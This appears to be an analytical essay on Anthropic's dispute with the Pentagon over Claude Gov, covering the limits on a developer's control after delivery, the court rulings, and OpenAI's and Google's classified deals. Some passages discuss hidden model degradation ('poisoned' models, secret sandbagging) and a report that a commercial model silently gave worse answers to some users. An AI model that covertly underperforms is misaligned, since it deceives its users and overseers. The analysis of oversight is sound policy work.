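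The April declaration complicates the picture of a steady retreat because it revived the claim that Anthropic could influence a model after delivery. It also mentioned cleared Anthropic engineers. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could give those engineers access, and that they would work under the Pentagon's oversight and on its instructions. Anthropic seems right about who controls access, but a cleared engineer working on a live system is still a possible route for information or influence, and the only one in the record that does not depend on delivering a new model.

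Both sides were arguing against their usual interests. Anthropic, which markets itself on safety, swore that it could not enforce its own rules, while the Pentagon, which wanted no vendor to have a veto, spent March arguing that Anthropic had one. If cloud hosting had given Anthropic the control it is supposed to provide, Michael's memorandum would have been much closer to the truth.

### Changing the model

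Anthropic could change Claude Gov only by offering a complete replacement, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon tested. According to the district court, they gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its behaviour with baselines from other tests and with human responses. Anthropic responded to their feedback and requests, but the Pentagon decided whether and when to deploy the new version. If the Pentagon declined, the old version would presumably keep running.

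This is a very slow way to respond to misuse. Suppose Anthropic learned that analysts were using Claude to compile files on Americans. On its commercial service, it could write a classifier to detect this and switch it on without changing the model. On the classified network, it would have to train a new model to refuse, deliver it, and wait for approval from the same customer whose conduct it was trying to stop.

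The tests would also make it easy for the Pentagon to reject an openly stricter model. A version that refused more military requests would do worse on prompts that imitated military work, and the Pentagon could keep the version it had. A restriction would be more likely to pass if it appeared only in situations the testers had not tried. But a hidden restriction is what the Pentagon meant by a poisoned model, and a developer that used one could fairly be accused of poisoning its model.

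There is disagreement over how likely the tests are to find hidden behaviour. The government gave the district court no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and the court held that worries about future models were not urgent because the Pentagon controlled when to deploy them. Two of the three appeals judges in Washington were less reassured. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas said that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their worry is reasonable, because testers can try only a sample of possible prompts. But it applies to every developer's models and concerns what goes into a model before delivery. It does not mean that Anthropic can control a copy that is already running.

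Anthropic's commercial conduct shows why a military customer might still worry about discovering during a war that a model had been secretly degraded for uses its developer disfavoured. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it silently gave worse answers to some users who wanted help training frontier language models. After a backlash, it agreed to move those users openly to an older model, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did anything similar to Claude Gov.

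### Withdrawing it

When the relationship broke down, the government, rather than Anthropic, withdrew Claude. On 27 February the GSA told agencies that its AI platform would suspend all Anthropic models immediately, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. These agencies could act quickly because they, or the platforms they used, controlled access.

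The Pentagon wanted more time and did not leave the choice to Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months. President Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Three days earlier, Hegseth had warned Anthropic that he might obtain Claude without the two restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

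Anthropic never tried to cut the Pentagon off. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move it to another supplier, and the company told the appeals court that it had no wish to veto military operations. If Anthropic had tried, its options would have been weak. The platform partners had agreed to the usage policy, so a breach by military users might have led to a dispute between Anthropic and a contractor such as Palantir. Ending that contract would not have erased the weights from a classified data centre, and Anthropic could not have confirmed that someone had deleted them because it had no access to the system.

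Refusing to supply the next model offered better leverage. A static copy keeps working, but it falls behind as competitors improve, and the government plainly cared about having Anthropic's newest work. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence. The district court cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. A developer with the best model can therefore bargain over the terms of future access, but it cannot stop a particular use today this way, and its leverage shrinks when other companies offer something nearly as good.

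Anthropic told the appeals court that, as a practical matter, it could influence how its models operated for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment". Before then, it could choose the training data, decide what the model would refuse, warn the customer about weaknesses, and negotiate the contract. These choices matter, but a manufacturer has similar ones before a sale, so running Claude in the cloud hardly affected Anthropic's influence over its use.

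### Claude and the war in Iran

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines military data and supports decisions, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

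The evidence for Claude's role comes from press reports. The Washington Post reported that the military used Maven with Claude as it struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, in an article that The News International ran in Pakistan as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Bloomberg's sources also described Claude as central to Maven, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*. The reports are consistent with each other and with Hegseth's order that Anthropic keep providing its services. But the number of targets struck does not show how many Claude helped to select, or whether it ranked targets, summarised intelligence or did something more routine.

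One strike that day hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Klare puts the dead at more than 170, mostly students, while a later Bloomberg report estimates that 120 children were killed. The New York Times reported, citing US officials, that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* describes press accounts that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. These reports do not establish that Claude had any role in choosing the school.

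Amodei did not know whether Claude had played a part in the strike either. When Bloomberg asked him in June, he answered that "we don't know exactly how these models were used" (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). More than three months had passed since the strike, which was among the most widely reported of the war. His answer matches what Anthropic had told the courts.

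In the same interview, Amodei said that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies. He explained that the principle is that a human makes the final decision, and he thought the military had followed it here, according to The Next Web (2026). He may have been relying on the Pentagon's assurances or his general understanding of how officers approve strikes, but a developer that cannot see how its model was used cannot check whether a human made a meaningful decision. After the raid on Caracas, a source had similarly told Axios that Anthropic believed the military had complied with its policy in every case.

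Amodei could still be right. The policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare but evidently allowed a model to help people choose targets. If an officer approved the strike using an old record that still showed the school as a military site, the strike was a catastrophe but did not breach the policy. Full access to the logs might not have prevented it, because a classifier designed to detect forbidden uses would not have flagged a permitted one. Access would have let Anthropic find out whether Claude had repeated or missed the error, which would help the company decide whether Claude is reliable enough for such work.

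### What carries over to OpenAI

Claude Gov shows that cloud hosting does not always let a developer verify that its red lines are being followed. The model ran in a data centre and its developer held a Top Secret clearance, but the developer could not see prompts, block answers, change the running model or switch it off.

OpenAI may not be in the same position. Anthropic supplied Claude through partner platforms, whereas OpenAI has a direct agreement and says it runs its own safety stack. Claude Gov's monitor scored prompts, which gives OpenAI's plan some technical support by showing that a classifier can run beside a model built for national security work. Anthropic had neither permission to read the scores nor a mechanism to act on them, but OpenAI may have negotiated for both.

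In a memo to staff that The Information published, Amodei reportedly called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He knew better than almost anyone how little a developer could do on these networks, but he was writing about a rival's contract within hours of his own company losing its place at the Pentagon. His opinion is therefore better evidence about Claude's deployment than about OpenAI's.

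The Pentagon's conduct is more informative, though it is mixed evidence. In early March Michael described a vendor's ability to alter a model during an operation as an unacceptable threat to national security. Days earlier, the Pentagon had reached an agreement with OpenAI that OpenAI says gives the company full discretion over its safety stack. If that discretion includes installing a new classifier that blocks prompts during an operation, OpenAI has the kind of power that Michael objected to.

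The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more. Its lawyers eventually conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left distrust of the company as their main argument. But on 24 February, three days before the OpenAI agreement, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon could choose from many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. This suggests that OpenAI's discretion may not extend to military operations.

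## The Pentagon's case against vendor control, and two court rulings

The Pentagon objects to any vendor having a veto over military operations. Anthropic had too little control over Claude to exercise one, but the objection would apply more strongly to a developer whose safeguards worked. Hegseth made the objection policy on 9 January 2026, weeks before the break with Anthropic. In an AI strategy memorandum, he directed officials to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the instruction appeared under a heading that called for replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

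### The military's argument

Commanders need to know that a tool will keep working once an operation has started. Suppose a headquarters uses a model to sort intelligence reports during an air campaign. After a few weeks, the staff no longer do the work by hand, and officers elsewhere plan around its output. If the model starts refusing to process one kind of report during heavy fighting, people may die while the staff rebuild the old process. A commander might reasonably prefer a less capable model that never refuses reports.

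In his March memorandum, Emil Michael described the risk from Anthropic as growing in stages. He wrote that it began as a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation". It grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when the company, by his account, asked for an approval role in operational decisions. Anthropic then took its case to the press. Finally, its leadership questioned a use of Claude during active operations, although Michael considered that use clearly allowed by the existing contract.

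The last complaint concerned an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor. Michael wrote that the question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the appeals court's opinion. Media reports in the court record linked the question to the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

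The Pentagon also argues that elected government should decide how the military uses lawful tools. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change surveillance law, and courts can stop an illegal programme, whereas Anthropic's executives are unelected and can rewrite a usage policy at will. Hegseth accused them of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". People who like Anthropic's two limits might object if another supplier refused to help defend an ally its owners disliked. With several suppliers on the same network, the military could have to fight under several usage policies at once.

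The Pentagon also worries about hidden limits. An officer who sees a model refuse a request can at least turn to another tool. But if a model secretly gave weaker analysis whenever its developer disapproved of an operation, the flaws would look like ordinary errors. In the California case, the government said that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter a model to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgments.

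Some opponents of the government's actions accept part of this. An early critique in Lawfare, a legal publication, found serious legal problems with the designation but said that, from the government's perspective, Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, stated the principle more moderately than Hegseth. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a company supplying a critical military tool while reserving control over its lawful uses.

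### Is an agreed limit a veto?

Anthropic's main reply is that a limit both sides know about in advance is not a veto. A helicopter's manual may forbid take-off above a certain weight, and commanders plan around that limit without seeing the manufacturer as part of the chain of command. Amodei made much the same case in his emails to Michael, saying that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He said publicly that the company had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its models on a case-by-case basis.

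The comparison works well for autonomous weapons but less well for surveillance. Anthropic did have a technical concern about surveillance, which was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But it also believed that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was never written to address. That may well be true, but it is a view about what the law ought to be, and the Pentagon's point about elected government is strongest here.

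Exceptions to a limit are also a problem for Anthropic's reply. In a declaration of 24 March, Michael traced the "approval role" to a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. Anthropic was presumably trying to be flexible, but an officer who has to call a company during an operation and wait for permission is in the position Michael objected to. A limit with no exceptions would have been less flexible but harder to call a veto.

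The executive's question to the contractor is weaker evidence for the Pentagon. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Suppliers sometimes ask awkward questions to find out whether their products are working, and treating those questions as threats will discourage them from asking.

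The other reply is that the government can buy from someone else, as Hegseth pointed out to Anthropic. This largely answers the argument about elected government, because a company that declines a sale has not taken a decision away from anyone.

Cancelling the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic would only partly address the worry about dependence, because replacing Claude was going to take months. Many products the Pentagon buys from contractors may also contain Claude, and cancelling the agreement would not remove it from them. The government told the California court that this was why ordinary purchasing rules were not enough. But Michael's memorandum does not include that reason, and the court noted that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracting with companies the government has suspended or barred.

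### Two statutes and two courts

On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that he would designate it a supply-chain risk unless it accepted "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. On 3 March, he signed determinations under two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, which include those used for intelligence, command and weapons. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

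The laws share much of their wording, but the differences decided the cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2011 defence authorisation act | 2018 procurement security act |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotaging a system, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting it | Sabotaging a product, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating it |
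| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |

Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress gave the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review exclusions under the 2018 act. That court could not hear most of Anthropic's other complaints, such as its challenge to the president's order (Dorf on Law, *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?*, 2026). A company has 60 days after notice of an exclusion to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

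Anthropic stood to lose more than its Pentagon contracts, because Hegseth had announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with it. Anthropic estimated that if the designation and all the restrictions stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and billions of dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

### The California ruling

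Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. Her order rests on three main grounds: retaliation for speech, lack of fair process, and misuse of section 3252.

For its speech claim, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Much of the evidence for the last point came from Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had raised the risk. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Judge Lin found that it had not proved this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon gave the company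 a security clearance and praised its product. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say that "we are very close here".

This is strong evidence that the Pentagon did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur. It is weaker evidence that the company's public statements caused the designation, because Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei published his refusal, and tied it to the contract term. Judge Lin answers that the dispute was already in the news by then, and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk before the news coverage began.

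She held that the government had to warn Anthropic and let it respond before labelling it a danger to national security, unless there was a real emergency, and she saw none.

The statutory ground matters most for developers. Section 3252 deals with an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Lin read this as covering hidden acts such as planting malicious code, but not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She said a company does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly. She also found that Hegseth had failed to explain to Congress what milder measures he had considered, as the law required. The record contained only stock statements that none were available.

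The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. It conceded that no statute authorised it.

Anthropic won a good deal in court, but it gained no say over military use. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her earlier temporary order had left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers by lawful means. Under her ruling, the government may refuse to buy a model because of the developer's limits, but it may not use section 3252 to label the developer a saboteur for setting them.

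### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In April the appeals court declined to suspend the exclusion while the case went on, but acknowledged "novel and difficult questions", according to the law firm Jones Walker. It also asked the parties whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

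The majority's reasoning depended on how it defined the verbs "manipulate" and "deny". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires secrecy or a bad motive. On this reading, a supplier poses a supply-chain risk if it might control its product in a way that withholds some of the product's function from the Pentagon.

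The court then applied this to Claude. Anthropic had argued that it could not touch a model once the Pentagon was running it, but the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. The majority was willing to assume that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

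The two courts therefore largely agreed about the technology, and neither based its decision on a secret switch. Judge Lin thought the Pentagon could deal with unwelcome changes by testing each new version and refusing to deploy any that contained them. The D.C. Circuit thought that a military that always needs the next version already depends on the company that trains it. Both points are correct, because the Pentagon can reject any new model but will fall behind if it keeps doing so.

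The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of choosing a milder alternative, and so avoid an inquiry into every use of Claude by every major contractor. It held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic received the supporting materials on 19 March, responded, and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June. It also rejected the due process claim, because the need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear from Anthropic after excluding it.

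The courts contradicted each other on speech, though both were judging decisions that Hegseth signed on the same day. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy on AI safety. In California, however, the government had described a worry that would remain "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Judge Lin took this as an admission that Anthropic could not have avoided exclusion by signing. The two accounts could both be true if the refusal destroyed the Pentagon's trust and a late signature would not have restored it. In that case, the contract term mattered mainly as a test of loyalty.

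Judge Henderson's dissent focused on the word "manipulate". In the 2018 act it comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she argued that it should be read in light of those terms. On her reading, the law covers intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. She concluded that Congress never meant it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" the government dislikes.

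The text gives the majority some support, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. The act also refers to "any person", while section 3252 refers to an adversary. The majority relied on this kind of difference when it said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the older law. But the dictionary meanings of "manipulate" and "deny" cover much of normal business. A company that sells word processors decides how they work and refuses to allow some uses, and nobody would call it a supply-chain risk. If the definition fits nearly every software supplier, the defense secretary is left to choose among them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority's reliance on a dictionary and argued that Congress's own statements point to a different kind of threat.

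### Whether a working safeguard can justify exclusion

Judge Henderson wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Safeguards depend on that same willingness and ability, so if she is right, making a safeguard more effective also strengthens the legal case for removing its developer.

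Her dissent may describe the majority's position too broadly, as dissents tend to do. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion about Claude, not that every model with safeguards is a supply-chain risk, and it deferred heavily to the Pentagon on national security. Michael's reasons included Anthropic's refusal to permit all lawful uses, its ability to alter guardrails and weights, and the executive's question about a live operation. A future court could read the ruling as depending on all of these reasons together.

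The second of those reasons does not narrow the ruling, because every developer can alter the guardrails and weights of its next model. The third rests on a conversation that Anthropic says the Pentagon misunderstood. Anthropic differed from other developers in openly refusing to allow certain lawful uses. A developer that takes the same position today would find it hard to distinguish its case from Anthropic's.

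The ruling concerns only limits on *lawful* uses. A classifier that blocks only illegal surveillance withholds nothing that the Pentagon is entitled to, so a developer could defend it as consistent with an "any lawful use" contract. That defense is hard to maintain in practice because a classifier will block some lawful work by mistake, and the majority's definition does not depend on whether the developer meant to block it. Still, an occasional error that the developer promptly fixes is a poor basis for calling a company a national security risk, and even a deferential court might agree.

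The Pentagon is also allowed, but not required, to use the exclusion. That discretion helps a developer the Pentagon likes but offers little reassurance to others. Judge Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### A safeguard the Pentagon has accepted

OpenAI says its agreement gives it full discretion over its safety stack. Suppose that is correct, and an OpenAI classifier blocks a lawful request on a classified network. Under the majority's definitions, OpenAI has controlled how its product operates and declined to allow a use, which looks like "manipulating" the product to "deny" a function.

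OpenAI would have a good answer. The Pentagon agreed to buy a model with that safety stack around it, so the blocked use was never part of the product and OpenAI would not be withholding anything the Pentagon had bought. The Pentagon would also struggle to explain why it had knowingly accepted a danger to national security. Anthropic could not make this argument as directly, because its restrictions were in a usage policy that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted, and the Pentagon itself then demanded their removal.

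But Anthropic's experience suggests that the Pentagon's past acceptance of restrictions does not protect a developer for long. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years, but once Hegseth wanted different terms, he treated the company's insistence on keeping the restrictions as a threat. The Pentagon could do the same to OpenAI when the contract comes up for renewal, or sooner. It could demand that OpenAI turn off a classifier and treat a refusal as evidence of risk.

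The D.C. ruling probably does not affect an agreed safety stack as long as the Pentagon accepts it. If the Pentagon changes its mind, OpenAI may have a claim for breach of contract, but the ruling gives the Pentagon a way to remove OpenAI from its supply chain while that claim is pending. This risk gives developers a reason to use their discretion sparingly.

The ruling also gives developers less reason to be candid. Anthropic told the Pentagon which uses it would not allow and offered to leave. A developer that signed an "any lawful use" contract and secretly trained its model to perform badly at some of those uses would avoid such a dispute, at least until the training was discovered. Few companies would risk this, because it would be sabotage even on Judge Henderson's narrow reading. Developers are more likely to stop asking for limits on lawful use.

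Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The two rulings together do not require contractors to do so. They let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them, but the general ban on doing business with Anthropic remains unlawful. Even so, a contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere than to prove which projects used it, and Anthropic would then lose more business over its limits on military use than the court approved.

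### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either before the same three judges or before the full court. Anthropic argues that the majority's rule gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Judge Lin's ruling. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

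Anthropic's chances of a hearing before the full D.C. Circuit may be better than usual. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) counted three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. He wrote on 20 November that he expected the full court to take Anthropic's case. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but the sharp dissent and the conflict with the California ruling give the judges reasons to hear it.

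The California case could also continue on appeal. The government appealed Judge Lin's temporary March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Her final judgment in August has probably made that appeal moot, and a new one would have to address her findings on retaliation as well as the statute.

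A complete victory for Anthropic would remove the label but leave the January memorandum in force. The Pentagon could still demand "any lawful use" in every contract and reject any developer that refused. A developer could state its limits openly without the government calling it a saboteur, but it could keep those limits in a military contract only if the Pentagon wanted its model badly enough to accept them.

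## Google's classified Gemini agreement: filters adjusted at the government's request

On 27 April 2026, two months after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Google accepted them and agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. The deal amended the contract worth up to $200 million that Google had signed the year before, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). Under the reported terms, Google kept less control than OpenAI says it kept, even though Google runs its own cloud and so should have had the best chance of keeping some.

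Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published the contract. Its terms are known only from press reports, mainly one by The Information, a technology news site that cited a single person familiar with the matter. The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is 'proud' of Pentagon AI contract* separately reports most of the terms, citing people familiar with them. The duty to adjust filters has less support. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, also described it in a post on X after trying for two months to prevent the deal, but he may have been relying on The Information's report.

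### What the reported terms do

The contract reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose". It also states that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, including the choice of their targets, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

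The sentence about surveillance and weapons probably does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said that such wording indicates that a use is unwelcome but does not make it a breach of contract, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to be involved between the choice of a target and the order to fire.

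The wording on surveillance may be weaker still. The phrase about human oversight comes at the end of the sentence and could apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, the contract does not even discourage mass surveillance of Americans, as long as there is suitable human oversight. Some of the vagueness came from Google, which proposed during the negotiations to limit uses without "appropriate" human oversight, The Information reported.

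The clause on vetoes is probably less significant than it sounds. Software suppliers do not normally have a veto over military operations, and the clause mainly stops Google from arguing that the sentence before it created one. The clause covers only lawful decisions, so Google could still object to an illegal use if it found out about one.

### Who has the last word on a filter

The duty to adjust filters could change the model's day-to-day behavior without any retraining. Raising the risk score at which a filter blocks prompts lets more of them through, including more of those the filter was meant to stop.

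The Pentagon has good reason to want the filters adjusted at its request, because a filter designed for the public may block routine military questions. Google's duty to adjust them might amount to little more than technical support.

The duty could also extend to filters that work as Google intended. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Bullock reads the agreement as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. He said that OpenAI's contract appeared to have no such requirement, although OpenAI had published only a small part of it and other clauses might undermine the company's assurances. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

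| | Claude Gov | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best public evidence | Court findings and sworn statements | The company's account and a few clauses | Press reports of an unpublished contract |
| Limit on surveillance of Americans | Contractual ban on mass surveillance | Ban on deliberate surveillance, including with purchased data | Statement that the system "should not be used" for it, perhaps only if no human oversees it |
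| Who controls the filters | Not Anthropic, which could not operate any after delivery | OpenAI, by its own account | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |

OpenAI and Google both supply models for isolated government networks, and each could run much the same classifier on much the same servers, so hosting does not explain the difference between them. If the classifier blocked a lawful request to compile profiles of several hundred people, the Pentagon could require Google to help loosen it. If OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon would have to persuade OpenAI to loosen its classifier.

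Google may still have some room to resist. A duty to "help" could let it propose a narrower change or take its time. The reported clause also concerns settings and filters, which are separate from the refusals trained into Gemini's weights. Gemini could keep refusing a request even after Google removed every filter, unless the contract also requires Google to retrain the model.

Google could also learn something about how the Pentagon uses Gemini from its requests for filter changes. If officials asked Google to stop blocking prompts about named individuals, Google would learn that users were sending such prompts and that the Pentagon wanted them answered. This would be a crude way to monitor use, and Google would lose it if Pentagon staff could change the settings themselves.

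Complying with the government's requests also gives Google some legal protection. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion partly because the company might withhold functions the Pentagon wanted, and it is much harder to accuse a developer of that if it loosens its filters on request.

### Gemini behind an air gap

Google already sells a way to run Gemini on an isolated network. Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that runs on machines at the customer's site, and it has an air-gapped edition. Gemini became generally available on that edition in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025).

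The Pentagon probably uses Google Distributed Cloud for the April agreement, though nobody has publicly confirmed this. The product was authorized to handle Secret and Top Secret data, and Google had said customers could use Gemini at both levels. The contract talks covered adding racks of graphics processors to it, because the approved sites had little computing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips*. The two sides also discussed installing TPUs, the chips Google designs for its own AI work, in classified facilities for the first time.

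The agreement gives the Pentagon access to Gemini through an API, which lets other software send prompts to the model, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. An analyst might therefore use Gemini through a Pentagon or contractor application, without using a Google product directly.

**Hardware.** Google supplies the air-gapped system as a package of hardware and software, and customers cannot install the software on machines they choose themselves. A working system needs as few as four racks, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped frequently asked questions*. Who owns the machines seems to depend on the deal. Google charges by the month for a trial configuration, but Shirodkar (2025), who runs the product at Google, wrote that customers could buy the Nvidia systems for Gemini from Google or from other sellers. This kind of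 cloud can therefore be a few racks that the customer owns and keeps in its own building.

Google, a partner or both together can run the system, and the customer can set requirements for the operators' citizenship and security clearances, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. In Luxembourg, the company Telindus installs, maintains, controls and updates the system, while Google supplies the platform, according to Telindus' *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. If the Pentagon used a similar arrangement, Google would be almost as removed from the operation of its model as Anthropic was from that of Claude Gov. If cleared Google employees ran the machines, the company would at least have staff on site.

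The system never has to connect to Google, so someone has to carry software updates in. For a smaller appliance in the same product family, Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* instructs staff to download the files from Google's online storage to a laptop and transfer them. The larger system has a security scanner that periodically receives new threat signatures despite the air gap. A new misuse classifier could presumably be delivered the same way, but the Pentagon would decide whether to let it in.

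The system collects operational and audit logs on site and can send them to a separate security system, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*. Whoever manages the system can choose how long to keep the logs. They could help an investigator, but audit logs often record only who used a service and when, and Google does not promise that these include the text of prompts. The system sends nothing to Google automatically, and Google would need permission to read the logs.

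Owning the cloud business therefore gives Google only limited control. Google designed the logging, the access controls and the update process, and could build a good monitoring system into them. But it designed this product for customers who want to be independent of Google, so it has no connection through which to switch off a running copy of Gemini. It could stop supplying updates and support, which would hurt the Pentagon over time.

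### The employees' letter

Hundreds of Google employees had warned about this loss of control before the company signed. On 27 April they sent a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified work. The Next Web reported that more than 580 people had signed, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. By early May, about 1,000 had signed. The signatories argued that Google could not monitor or limit how the military used its AI on air-gapped networks, so harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). They also asked Google to disclose its defence contracts and to set up a permanent ethics board with employees on it.

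The letter somewhat overstates the technical problem. A filter inside an air-gapped system can still block a prompt, and a cleared employee could read a log if the Pentagon allowed it. Google could have asked for those rights in the contract. But the reported terms give Google no right to inspect anything and require it to help loosen its filters, so the employees' conclusion looks stronger now than when they wrote the letter.

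Google replied the next day in a memo to staff that did not address monitoring. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote that Google had "proudly" worked with defence departments since its earliest days. He cited earlier classified work on cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and veterans' healthcare. Few people would object to most of these uses, but the new agreement covers any lawful use.

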